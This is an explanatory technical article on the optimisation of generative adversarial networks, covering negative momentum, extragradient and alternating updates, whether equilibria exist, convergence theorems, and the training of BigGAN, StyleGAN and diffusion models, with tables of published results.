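Negative momentum subtracts a fraction of the previous step from the current one instead of adding it. The table shows how much the distance from the equilibrium changes per step for V = xy at h = 0.1, once the motion has settled into a regular pattern.

| Momentum fraction | Simultaneous steps | Alternating steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grows by 0.5% | No lasting change |
| −0.5 | Grows by 0.07% | Shrinks by 0.15% |

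With alternating steps and a momentum of +0.5, the distance grows by about 3% per step. Negative momentum turns the closed orbit of alternating play into an inward spiral, but it only slows the divergence of simultaneous play. This may partly explain why Radford and colleagues found that DCGAN trained better with less momentum.

Bailey and colleagues list negative momentum among the methods proved to converge in zero-sum games. The analysis cited by Gidel and colleagues concerns bilinear games, so it too does not cover GANs with deep networks.

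### Tests on CIFAR-10

Gidel and colleagues combined the look-ahead rules with Adam and tested them on CIFAR-10, without a proof that the combination converges. They searched extensively over Adam's settings, then trained each method five times for 500,000 generator updates. The table gives their results for WGAN-GP with a residual network, a deep design in which each block adds its output to its input. The last two columns use averages of the generator's weights. The uniform average counts all updates in the run equally, while the exponential average mostly reflects about the last 10,000.

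| Update rule | Inception score, no averaging | FID, no averaging | FID, uniform average | FID, exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 7.51 | 23.74 | 26.29 | 21.89 |
| Alternating Adam, five discriminator steps | 7.57 | 21.65 | 19.91 | 20.69 |
| Adam with extragradient | 7.90 | 19.42 | 18.13 | 16.78 |
| Adam with extrapolation from the past | 7.84 | 19.95 | 22.45 | 17.85 |
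| Optimistic Adam | 7.98 | 18.88 | 21.23 | 16.91 |

Extrapolation from the past computes each trial position using the gradient saved from the previous trial position. With plain gradient steps, it is equivalent to the optimistic rule, but the two differ slightly when combined with Adam.

All three look-ahead rules beat both baselines here without averaging. The advantage was less consistent with the smaller DCGAN networks. With weight clipping, extragradient reached an Inception score of 6.38 and simultaneous Adam 6.05, but extrapolation from the past reached 5.98 and Optimistic Adam 5.74. With a gradient penalty, alternating Adam scored 6.25 and extragradient 6.22 without averaging. The best score with a gradient penalty was 6.51, from alternating Adam with a uniform average.

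The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of alternation, because the alternating runs took five discriminator steps per generator step and the simultaneous runs took one. Gidel and colleagues did find that extragradient was less sensitive to the learning rate, so a new model needs less tuning.

### A Wasserstein GAN with four parameters

Even a small extension of the GAN V = w(μ − b) takes it outside the class of monotone games. Gemp and Mahadevan studied a generator that also learns the spread of the data, G(z) = az + b, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The critic scores a number s as w₂s² + w₁s. If the data have mean μ and variance σ², the value function is

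V = w₂(σ² + μ² − a² − b²) + w₁(μ − b).

The generator minimises V, but V is concave in a whenever w₂ is positive. The game is therefore not monotone, and the theorems for extragradient do not apply. If w₂ stays at 0 and a stays fixed, V reduces to w₁(μ − b), and extragradient converges. According to Gemp and Mahadevan's analysis, no existing GAN training method, including extragradient, alternating steps and unrolling, converged in the full game from every starting point.

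They proposed a rule called Crossing-the-Curl, which moves at right angles to the plain gradient step, towards the centre of the rotation. In V = xy, this direction leads straight to the equilibrium. They proved that a method based on the rule converges with high probability, in any number of dimensions, for GANs with a linear generator and a quadratic critic. They also warned that the rule can make training unstable in games where plain gradient steps would have converged.

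### What alternation adds

Alternation, unlike extragradient, needs no extra gradients. Bailey and colleagues measured its benefit by regret, which is what a fixed choice would have earned against the opponent's actual moves minus what the player earned. When players take turns, a player faces each of the opponent's positions twice, before and after its own update.

In V = xy, the maximiser moves from y to y′ = y + hx while the minimiser stays at x. Its earnings from that position are x(y + y′), which equals (y′² − y²)/h. When these amounts are added up over a run, all the intermediate terms cancel. If the maximiser starts at y₀ and ends at y_T, its regret against a fixed choice y\* is

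[(y\* − y₀)² − (y\* − y_T)²]/h,

which can never exceed (y\* − y₀)²/h. With h = 0.1, y₀ = 0 and y\* = 1, the regret stays at or below 10 however long the game lasts.

Bailey and colleagues proved the same bound for choices made up of many numbers, whatever the opponent does. For simultaneous steps, the guarantees they cite allow regret to grow like √T over T steps. Most of those guarantees require shrinking steps or a step size chosen for the length of the run, though one covers any fixed step size in bounded two-dimensional games. The proof for alternating steps requires the player's payoff to be linear in its own choice. This holds for the GAN that matches only the mean, but not when the generator chooses the weights of a deep network.

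Bailey and colleagues also proved that when the players take alternating steps in an unconstrained bilinear game, with a step size below a limit set by the payoffs, they almost always keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started, so low regret does not make them settle.

Alternating steps do converge if V curves by at least a fixed amount upwards in every direction the minimiser can move and downwards in every direction the maximiser can move. For such games, *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* proves that alternating steps starting near the solution reduce the distance to it by at least a fixed percentage per step. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) argues for alternation in the same class of games if the gradients change at a limited rate. It also analyses a variant, Alex-GDA,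 that computes its gradients at extrapolated points.

A GAN at its ideal solution falls outside this class. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that a constant discriminator gives every generator the same score, so V is flat in the generator's weights. Alternation can still help there. In the Dirac-GAN with a zero-centred penalty of weight γ = 0.1, a simultaneous step of size h near the equilibrium multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 0.1h + 0.25h². At the best step size, h = 0.2, halving the distance takes about 138 steps. Alternating steps remove the 0.25h² term, leaving a factor of 1 − 0.1h. This allows much larger steps, and at h = 1 the distance halves in about 13 rounds.

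### Games with probabilities

In games such as matching pennies, the players adjust probabilities, which must stay between 0 and 1. If a gradient step would take a player outside this range, the player moves to the nearest permitted point instead. In October 2025, Nan and colleagues proved that the average of alternating steps converges at a rate of 1/T in such games if some equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. They measured progress by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain if each switched to its best reply to the other's average strategy.

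For matching pennies, their theorem allows step sizes up to ¼ and limits the gap to at most 44/T, or 0.0044 after 10,000 rounds. The proof uses an energy equal to the squared distance from the equilibrium minus a small correction, similar to the quantity that alternating steps conserve in V = xy. In their simulation of rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies first hit the limits of the permitted range, and each collision lowered the energy. The strategies then circled without touching the limits, the energy stayed constant, and the gap of the average fell in proportion to 1/T.

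If some moves have zero probability at every equilibrium, the energy can rise again. For these games, Nan and colleagues proved the 1/T rate only when the players start close enough to an equilibrium. They also searched numerically for the worst bilinear game on bounded convex sets, using runs of up to 50 steps and the best fixed step size for each run length. The worst-case gap shrank at a rate approaching 1/T with alternating steps, but simultaneous steps appeared limited to 1/√T. This is strong evidence that alternation helps more widely, but it does not prove the rate for longer runs.

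Optimistic methods already had a 1/T guarantee in these games, and Nan and colleagues did not claim that alternation was better in theory. A GAN would be such a game only if V were the payoff and each side drew its network at random from a fixed, finite list and trained only the probabilities.

### Why an average can converge when the players do not

The minimiser's alternating update in V = xy is x(t+1) = x(t) − hy(t). Adding up T of these updates gives

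average of y = (x(0) − x(T)) / (hT).

The players stay on an ellipse, so the numerator cannot exceed the ellipse's width, while the denominator grows with T. The average of y therefore approaches 0 at a rate of 1/T, and a similar sum gives the same result for x. Neither player converges, but positions on opposite sides of the orbit cancel in the average. The same formula holds for simultaneous steps, but x(T) then grows exponentially, and the average diverges along with it.

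An average position is useful in a bilinear game because its payoff against any fixed opponent equals the average payoff of the positions being averaged. This is not true of network weights. For example, a generator G(z) = cdz with weights (c, d) reproduces the noise z exactly at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so both settings are perfect if the data have the same distribution as the noise. Their average, (0, 0), outputs 0 for every z, which is complete mode collapse.

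One could avoid this problem by storing many past generators and choosing one at random for each sample, which averages the distributions instead of the weights. V is linear in p_g, so the mixture's payoff against any fixed discriminator is the average of its members' payoffs. But this would not guarantee an equilibrium, because the regret bound does not hold when the players train the weights of deep networks. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore looked for updates whose last iterate is good.

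Averaging weights can still help. In the CIFAR-10 table, the exponential average improved the FID of every method, and large image models use it too. A plausible reason is that weights from a short stretch of training are similar enough for the generator's output to change almost linearly between them. The uniform average includes much older weights, and it worsened the FID of three of the five methods. Gidel and colleagues observed that uniform averaging produced slightly blurrier samples.

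## Whether an equilibrium exists and can be found, 2017 to 2026

Update rules such as extragradient can converge to an equilibrium only if the game has one. The 2014 proof shows that one exists when the players have unlimited capacity, but two networks of limited size may have none. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) studied when such networks have an equilibrium, and what a generator has learned once a limited discriminator can no longer tell its samples from real data.

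### What a limited discriminator can detect

In the small GAN V = w(μ − b), the critic multiplies each number by w, so it can compare only averages. A generator that always outputs the mean of the data therefore gets the same average score as the data, whatever the value of w. Similarly, if the critic's score on the ring of eight clusters is linear in the two coordinates, a generator can match the data's average score by producing only the centre of the ring, where there are no data.

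Arora and colleagues proved a general version for discriminators with p parameters. They defined the neural net distance between two distributions, which for the Wasserstein loss is the largest difference in average score that any discriminator of the given design can achieve. A sample of somewhat more than p/ε² examples is enough to estimate this distance to within ε. The exact bound includes a constant and a logarithmic factor. It also assumes that the loss is bounded, so a loss that uses a logarithm needs a small constant added inside it. The proof works because a network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different discriminators, so a moderate sample gives nearly the right average for all of them at once.

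The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance lack this property. Arora and colleagues considered a Gaussian in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre. When d is large, two independent draws are nearly always about 1.41 apart. A set of samples is therefore at least 1.1 from the Gaussian in Wasserstein distance, unless the number of samples is exponential in d. Estimating the distance from samples would thus make a perfect generator appear far from the data and one that had memorised the training set appear perfect.

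The neural net distance avoids this problem but has another. If a sample of about p/ε² examples is nearly indistinguishable from the full distribution, so is a generator that produces only those examples. Giving the discriminator more real data does not help, because its capacity limits what it can distinguish.

For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, far more than the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. A generator could therefore memorise its training data undetected, but the theorem does not explain why one would collapse to a handful of images. Much shorter lists might also pass, since the theorem gives only a sufficient length. Arora and colleagues reported that experiments in a follow-up study had confirmed the lack of diversity.

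### Approximate equilibria for mixtures of networks

If the generator and discriminator are each a single network, any equilibrium between them must be in pure strategies. Arora and colleagues turned games like rock-paper-scissors into small GANs that have no such equilibrium. As in matching pennies, an equilibrium does exist if the players can use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy for the generator is a collection of generators, one of which is picked at random for each sample.

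They proved that about p/ε² generators, again up to a constant and a logarithm, are enough for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In this equilibrium the discriminator outputs ½ for every input. The proof assumes that a single generator can produce any chosen point almost exactly. An infinite mixture of such generators can reproduce the data distribution, and a random selection from the mixture is close enough to that distribution that no discriminator with p parameters can reliably tell the two apart. The selected generators together produce little more than a list of random examples from the data, so the theorem's equilibrium may be the memorising generator that a limited discriminator cannot detect.

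The mixture also fits into a single network with one more layer. Part of the noise selects one of the generators, and large negative inputs switch the others off. The combined network needs on the order of p²/ε² parameters, which for p = 1,000,000 is more than a trillion. Arora and colleagues left open whether the convolutional networks used in practice have pure equilibria, and pointed out that backpropagation may not find an equilibrium even if one exists.

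They also trained mixtures of five generators and five discriminators on CIFAR-10. The mixture of DCGANs reached an Inception score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single DCGAN. A DCGAN with five times as many parameters, tuned over 27 settings, reached only 7.34, so size alone does not explain the gain. But the theorem requires far more than five networks, so the experiment supports mixtures as a practical technique more than it supports the theorem.

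### A game with no Nash equilibrium

A generator that matches the data exactly forms a Nash equilibrium with a constant discriminator. But a generator that exactly matches a finite training set has overfitted, and limits on the generator's weights often make an exact match impossible. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore studied generators that cannot match the data exactly in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020).

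Their simplest example is a one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN. The data are Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation above 1, say 2. The generator outputs wz + u, where z is standard Gaussian noise and |w| is at most 1, so its samples are always less spread out than the data. Its best setting is w = 1 and u = 0, which gives the right mean and a Wasserstein distance of 0.798. The best critic against this generator is |x|, because the data tend to lie further from 0 than the generated samples.

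With that critic held fixed, the generator can raise its samples' scores by moving them all away from 0. The table shows the effect of shifting the generator's mean u while w stays at 1.

| Generator's mean u | V with the old critic | True Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 1.167 |
| 3 | −1.405 | 3.001 |

V falls without limit as the generator gets worse, so the best generator and its best critic do not form a Nash equilibrium, and neither does any other pair. For every permitted w and u, there is a best critic that is convex and nonconstant. That critic makes V concave in u, and a nonconstant concave function has no minimum when u can take any value.

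Farnia and Ozdaglar proved the same for the original GAN when the discriminator is unrestricted and the noise has as many dimensions as the data. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 and the generator is at w = 1 and u = 0, the optimal D is ⅓ at the centre but 0.94 at x = 3, so a generator trained against this fixed discriminator again moves its samples outwards.

If the data in the Wasserstein example are narrower than anything the generator can produce, the best critic is −|x|, which pulls samples towards 0. The generator then cannot improve by leaving u = 0, so u = 0 and this critic form a Nash equilibrium. Whether a generator that cannot match the data has an equilibrium therefore depends on the game, including the direction of the mismatch.

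A finite sample can remove the equilibrium even if the generator's family includes the true distribution. Zhang (2022), in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, studied random signals whose statistics do not change over time. The generator filters noise, and the discriminator compares the variance of real and generated signals along one direction. Because two finite samples differ at random, the generator can never match the variance along every direction at once. The discriminator picks the direction with the largest mismatch. If the discriminator keeps that direction fixed, the generator can remove the mismatch and bring V to 0, so no generator and discriminator form an equilibrium.

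Zhang found that the game can have a unique Nash equilibrium if the discriminator respects the symmetry of the signals, whose statistics stay the same after a shift in time. This equilibrium approaches the true generator as the sample grows. Other discriminator designs gave points that also approach the true generator but are not Nash equilibria, and gradient training was nearly stable around them.

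### Trained networks that fail the Nash test

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether trained GANs reach a Nash equilibrium. They trained three kinds of GAN on MNIST digits and CelebA faces for 200,000 generator steps: a Wasserstein GAN with clipped weights, WGAN-GP, and an original GAN with spectral normalisation, which limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weight matrices. They then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. At a Nash equilibrium, this extra training could not have lowered the generator's objective. In all six experiments the objective fell quickly, and the images lost their quality.

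The test rules out a local Nash equilibrium only at the point where training stopped. These games may still have an equilibrium elsewhere, and networks still circling one would also have failed the test.

In 2019 Hugo Berard and colleagues examined the curvature of GAN losses near the end of training. They found generators at stable points that were saddle points of the generator's loss, not minima, although the networks performed well. Zhang cites this observation and calls the reason for it an open problem. A generator at such a point could lower its loss if the discriminator stayed fixed, as in the Gaussian example at u = 0, but the discriminator's response apparently keeps it in place.

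To describe such points, Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed the proximal equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which the discriminator may adjust before the generator's move is scored:

V_prox(G, D) = the maximum over D′ of V(G, D′) − (λ/2)‖D′ − D‖².

The penalty measures how much the slopes of D′ and D differ on real data. A very large λ allows no adjustment, which gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium. At λ = 0 the discriminator adjusts fully, and the solutions are those of the minimax problem. For Wasserstein GANs, Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that the generator closest to the data forms a proximal equilibrium with its best critic. The proof assumes that blending the best critics for two generators gives the best critic for some third generator, or a similar condition. These conditions are hard to check for deep networks.

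They repeated the frozen-discriminator test with λ = 0.1, letting the discriminator adjust for 50 steps each time. The objective and the images now changed little, except for WGAN-GP on faces, where the objective still fell but only a third as much as before. Training on the modified objective from the start raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10 in all four comparisons, for example from 5.12 to 5.72 for one spectrally normalised GAN. This training used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with five in ordinary training, so some of the gain may come from the extra discriminator steps.

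### Local minimax points

A Nash equilibrium treats the players as moving at the same time, while the GAN problem, min over G of max over D, has an order. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, proposed a local solution that keeps this order. A point (x\*, y\*) is local minimax if it meets two conditions:

- With x\* fixed, the maximiser cannot gain by a small change to y\*.
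- The minimiser cannot gain by a small change to x\* if the maximiser may reply with any change to y\* up to some size r. This has to hold for every sufficiently small r.

Their example is V = −x² + 5xy − y² at (0, 0). With y fixed at 0, V becomes −x², so the minimiser gains by moving x away from 0, and the origin is not a Nash equilibrium. But the maximiser's best reply to x is y = 2.5x, which gives V = 5.25x². This is lowest at x = 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point.

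Farnia and Ozdaglar's Gaussian game works in the same way. If the generator shifts its mean to u, the best critic changes from |x| to |x − 2u|, and V rises to the true distance in the table. To follow the training, let the critic be |x − c|, so that c is its only weight, and keep w at 1. Near the solution u = c = 0, V is approximately a constant plus

0.8 × (cu − u²/2 − c²/4).

If the critic learns γ times as fast as the generator, the trace of the Jacobian (the sum of its eigenvalues) is 0.8/γ − 0.4, and the two players spiral in to the solution only if γ is above 2. At equal learning rates the eigenvalues are about 0.20 ± 0.53i, so the players spiral outwards. At γ = 4 the eigenvalues are about −0.10 ± 0.26i, and the players spiral inwards because the faster critic moves its kink to follow the generator soon enough to push the generator back.

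Jin and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small steps, the stable points of gradient descent-ascent as γ grows without limit are exactly the strict local minimax points, apart from degenerate points. A point is degenerate if V is flat, to second order, in some direction of the maximiser's weights. At a fixed γ the two sets can differ, and training can be stable at points that are neither local minimax nor its mirror image, local maximin.

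The exception for degenerate points includes the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN, so the theorem does not establish whether training converges there. Large discriminators also usually have many flat directions, because many changes to their weights leave their outputs on the data unchanged.

Local minimax points may also fail to exist. A global minimax point always exists if V is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets, but it need not be a local minimax point or even a point where the gradient is zero. Jin and colleagues proved that it is a local minimax point if every local maximum of the maximiser's problem is global and V curves downwards by at least a fixed amount around each one.

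### How hard a solution is to find

Finding a global Nash equilibrium or a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, because minimising a non-convex function is already NP-hard and is the special case in which the maximiser has no influence. In minimisation, however, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero in a number of steps that does not depend on the number of weights.

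Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2020 that finding even an approximate local min-max point of a smooth objective is PPAD-complete when linear constraints tie the two players' choices together. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find it. The three also proved, without relying on that belief, that any method that only queries values and gradients can need exponentially many queries. A standard GAN has no constraint linking the generator's weights to the discriminator's, so these results do not cover it directly. They also describe the worst case, so some games may be easier.

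One such case is a game in which the maximiser's problem is easy. Jin and colleagues analysed gradient descent for a minimiser whose opponent always replies within ε of the maximum. The method cannot end in a cycle. The squared size of a smoothed version of the gradient of max over y of V falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, down to a floor proportional to ε. This resembles the procedure of the 2014 proof, but it works on the weights and guarantees only a nearly flat point, not the data distribution. In a GAN, finding the opponent's reply is itself a non-convex problem.

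Without such an opponent, training can settle into a cycle that contains no solution. Ya-Ping Hsieh, Panayotis Mertikopoulos and Volkan Cevher proved in 2020 that a wide class of methods, including extragradient, can converge to such cycles with probability as close to 1 as one likes. Two weights are enough. Take

V = xy + 0.1(y²/2 − y⁴/4),

where x is the minimiser's choice and y the maximiser's. The gradient is zero only at (0, 0), which is not a solution, because the maximiser gains by moving away from y = 0 in either direction.

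In continuous time, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 0.2y²(1 − y²), so the players drift outwards while y is between −1 and 1 and inwards while it is outside that range. Over a full turn, these movements cancel at a distance of about 1.15, and players who start nearer or further away end up circling at roughly that distance. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), but training does not stop at them because the minimiser's gradient is not zero there.

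Extragradient removes the cycling in V = xy, but here its pull toward the equilibrium is proportional to the step size. With steps of 0.01, it reduces the distance from the equilibrium only to about 1.1.

### Global convergence for wide networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) proved in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that, for a class of games between two neural networks, alternating gradient steps from a random start converge to a Nash equilibrium at an exponential rate with high probability. They described it as the first such result for games that involve two-layer networks.

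The first condition is a hidden convex-concave structure. V must be convex in the minimising network's outputs and concave in the maximising network's outputs, but it can have any shape as a function of the weights. More precisely, V must be the sum of a strongly convex cost on the minimising network's outputs, a term that is linear in each network's outputs, and the negative of a strongly convex cost on the maximising network's outputs. A strongly convex function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

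This structure leads to the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) inequality. For a single loss f with minimum f\*, the inequality is

‖∇f‖² ≥ 2μ(f − f\*), with μ > 0.

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition allows a function f to be non-convex but requires a steep slope wherever f is far above its minimum, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The two-sided version applies the same condition to each player's objective while the other player stays fixed.

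A network with two weights shows how the inequality can hold or fail. Suppose the output is the product cd and the loss is f = ½(cd − 1)², which is strongly convex in the output but not in the weights. The squared gradient of f is 2(c² + d²)f, so μ = c² + d² works as long as the weights stay away from (0, 0). At (0, 0) the gradient is zero although f is ½, so training would be stuck. In larger networks, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of the outputs takes the place of √(c² + d²). It measures how well small weight changes can move the outputs in every direction.

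Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis draw the starting weights from Gaussians with suitably small variances. If the network is wide enough, the smallest singular value is then very likely to start well above zero, and it stays well above zero within a ball around the starting weights. The rest of the proof bounds the length of the path that alternating training takes and shows that the path never leaves the ball. The proof relies on alternating steps because simultaneous steps can diverge in games that satisfy the two-sided inequality.

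The required width grows in proportion to n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is how many numbers each one contains. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, this gives about 40 billion hidden units, ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on the curvature of the loss.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give GANs as an example of hidden convex-concave structure, because V is linear in p_g and concave in D. But a standard GAN does not meet most of the theorem's conditions.

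| Condition | Standard GAN |
|---|---|
| V is strongly convex in the generator's outputs | V is linear in p_g, and generally not convex in the samples G(z) that the network outputs |
| The coupling is linear in each network's outputs | log(1 − D) is not linear in D |
| A saddle point exists | True if the generator can match the data, otherwise uncertain |
| Both networks have one hidden layer, smooth activations and a width of order n³/d | Networks are deep, often convolutional, and far narrower |
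| The players alternate, and the minimiser's step size is at most 1/18 of the maximiser's | Many runs alternate, but with more similar step sizes |

The obstacle in the first row is the most serious, because a wider network would not remove it. The Wasserstein loss has the required linear coupling but no curvature on either side. Adding a penalty on the generator's outputs would supply the curvature, but it would usually move the solution away from the data distribution, as the generator penalty of Giagtzoglou and colleagues does in a Dirac-GAN whose data do not lie at 0.

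The theorem also concerns a fixed training set, so even a GAN that met every condition could converge to a generator that reproduces its training examples.

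## Large models trained without a general guarantee, 2018 to 2026

No convergence theorem covers a deep GAN that starts from random weights and trains on photographs. Researchers who built larger models therefore chose their losses, penalties and learning rates by experiment.

### Seven losses with the same tuning budget

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN losses on equal terms. Five were the saturating and non-saturating losses of 2014, the Wasserstein loss with clipped weights, WGAN-GP and DRAGAN. The other two were the least-squares GAN (LSGAN), which replaces the logarithms with squared errors, and BEGAN, whose discriminator reconstructs each image and scores it by the reconstruction error. All seven used the same network designs, except that BEGAN needed its own kind of discriminator.

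For each loss and dataset, Lucic and colleagues tried 100 random combinations of settings. Both networks shared a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.01, and the discriminator took either one or five steps per generator step. The search also varied momentum, batch normalisation and the weight of any penalty. They scored each run by the lowest FID it reached, then used the best combination for 50 more runs, each starting from new random weights. The table gives the mean FID of these 50 runs, excluding outliers. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

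| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| Wasserstein, clipped | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the losses can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and found no evidence that any consistently beats the non-saturating loss. Their table only partly supports this. The ranking changes between datasets, with WGAN-GP first on CelebA and last on MNIST. But the clipped Wasserstein GAN had a better (lower) mean score than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, though only by 0.1 on MNIST. The CelebA scores also differ by a factor of two.

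However, when Lucic and colleagues chose narrow ranges of settings on Fashion-MNIST and reused them on other datasets, the ranges still suited the non-saturating GAN, while the Wasserstein GAN was more sensitive to the change of dataset. A researcher who can do only a few runs may therefore do better with the non-saturating loss.

Every loss was very sensitive to its settings, and none was clearly more stable than the rest. Some LSGAN runs failed badly even with the best settings. The scores come from the best moment of each run, so they do not show whether training settled. Even the best GAN was far from perfect, with an FID of 55 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 5 between two samples of real images. Lucic and colleagues warned that larger networks and harder datasets might reveal bigger differences between the losses.

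### BigGAN and its collapses

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained much larger GANs on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, giving both networks the category labels. Their model, BigGAN, used the hinge loss. The discriminator's loss is zero for a real image once its output u exceeds 1, and for a generated image once u is below −1. The generator is trained to raise the average u of its samples.

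Brock and colleagues trained the discriminator for two steps per generator step, which worked best of the ratios from one to six that they tried. The discriminator's learning rate was 0.0002, four times the generator's 0.00005. Both networks used spectral normalisation and Adam without momentum. The team produced images using an exponential average of the generator's weights.

Larger minibatches and wider networks improved the images but made training less stable, as the table shows for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

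| Images per minibatch | Parameters, millions | FID | Inception score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (earlier model) | 81.5 | 18.65 | 52.5 | Stable for 1,000,000 iterations |
| 512 | 81.5 | 15.30 | 58.8 | Stable for 1,000,000 iterations |
| 1,024 | 81.5 | 14.88 | 63.0 | Stable for 1,000,000 iterations |
| 2,048 | 81.5 | 12.39 | 76.9 | Collapsed at 732,000 |
| 2,048 | 173.5 | 9.54 | 93.0 | Collapsed at about 295,000 |
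| 2,048 (final design) | 158.3 | 8.51 | 99.3 | Collapsed at about 165,000 |

When a model collapsed, its image quality fell from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues therefore reported scores from weights saved just before the collapse.

To find the cause, they resumed training from 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse with one setting changed. Doubling both learning rates caused immediate collapse, although the same rates usually worked at the start of a run. Lowering only the discriminator's rate also caused immediate collapse. Lowering only the generator's rate could delay the collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving. Extra discriminator steps either made no difference or also stopped the images from improving.

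They then froze one network at a time. The discriminator kept improving steadily when the generator was frozen, but when the discriminator was frozen, the generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. This agrees with the 2014 warning about training the generator too far against a fixed discriminator. But ordinary training collapsed even though the discriminator had a higher learning rate and took more steps than the generator, so a lagging discriminator may not be the whole explanation.

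R1 prevented the collapse but lowered the Inception score, by 45% with a weight of 10 and by 20% with a weight of 1. Dropout in the discriminator had a similar effect. With the Wasserstein loss, the models would not train stably for more than a few thousand iterations, even with gradient penalties. Brock and colleagues got better images by leaving the discriminator less constrained and stopping before the collapse.

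One possible cause is memorisation. The discriminator classified more than 98% of its training images correctly, but only 50 to 55% of held-out images, no better than guessing. Brock and colleagues suggested that a discriminator that has memorised the real images receives almost no gradient from them. The generated images then push its outputs downwards until it suddenly misclassifies many real ones. Models trained on 292 million images from Google's JFT-300M dataset stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations, which fits this explanation. However, a smaller discriminator, which should also memorise less, gave worse results.

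### StyleGAN

Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed the generator but not the discriminator or the loss. Their model, StyleGAN, first transforms the noise z into a second list of numbers, which controls the image at every scale, from the pose of a head to the texture of its skin. They trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

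On FFHQ they used the non-saturating loss with an R1 weight of 10, and like Brock and colleagues they generated images with averaged weights. Their published code alternates one step of each network by default. They set the learning rate for the part of the generator that transforms z 100 times lower than for the rest, because training became unstable when that part was deep and had a high learning rate. On CelebA-HQ, another face dataset, they kept WGAN-GP and found that lowering the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.002 at high resolutions improved stability.

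Karras and colleagues started from an earlier NVIDIA model trained with WGAN-GP, which had an FID of 8.04 on FFHQ. Changing to R1, training for longer and tuning other details brought this down to 5.25, and the new generator reduced it to 4.40. With R1 the FID kept falling for considerably longer than with WGAN-GP, so they doubled the length of training to about 25 million images. Training was stable, but the FID was still falling slowly when it ended.

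*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) introduced StyleGAN2, which kept StyleGAN's loss and optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.002. It saved computation by applying the R1 penalty only once every 16 minibatches, with 16 times the weight. The best R1 weight varied considerably between datasets. Most runs used 10, but runs on photographs of churches and horses used 100.

R1 gave StyleGAN its best results on faces but lowered BigGAN's scores on ImageNet. The two models differ in architecture, loss and data, so it is unclear which difference matters most, though the data probably play some part. *StudioGAN* (2022), a benchmark of many GAN designs, found StyleGAN2 and its successor StyleGAN3 harder to train than BigGAN on datasets whose categories differ greatly.

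### The change to diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training adds a random amount of noise to a photograph, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy version. The loss is the mean squared error of this prediction. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often in hundreds of passes. The network has no opponent, so its task stays the same as it learns, whereas in a GAN every generator step changes the discriminator's task.

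*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) improved the network design and added classifier guidance, which uses an image classifier's gradient to steer each sample towards a chosen category. Guidance trades variety for image quality, much as Brock and colleagues had done by removing extreme values from BigGAN's noise. The table compares Dhariwal and Nichol's FIDs on ImageNet with those that Brock and colleagues published for BigGAN-deep, their deeper model, without this restriction on the noise.

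| Image size | BigGAN-deep | Guided diffusion | Guided diffusion with upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 by 128 | 5.7 | 2.97 | – |
| 256 by 256 | 6.9 | 4.59 | 3.94 |
| 512 by 512 | 7.5 | 7.72 | 3.85 |

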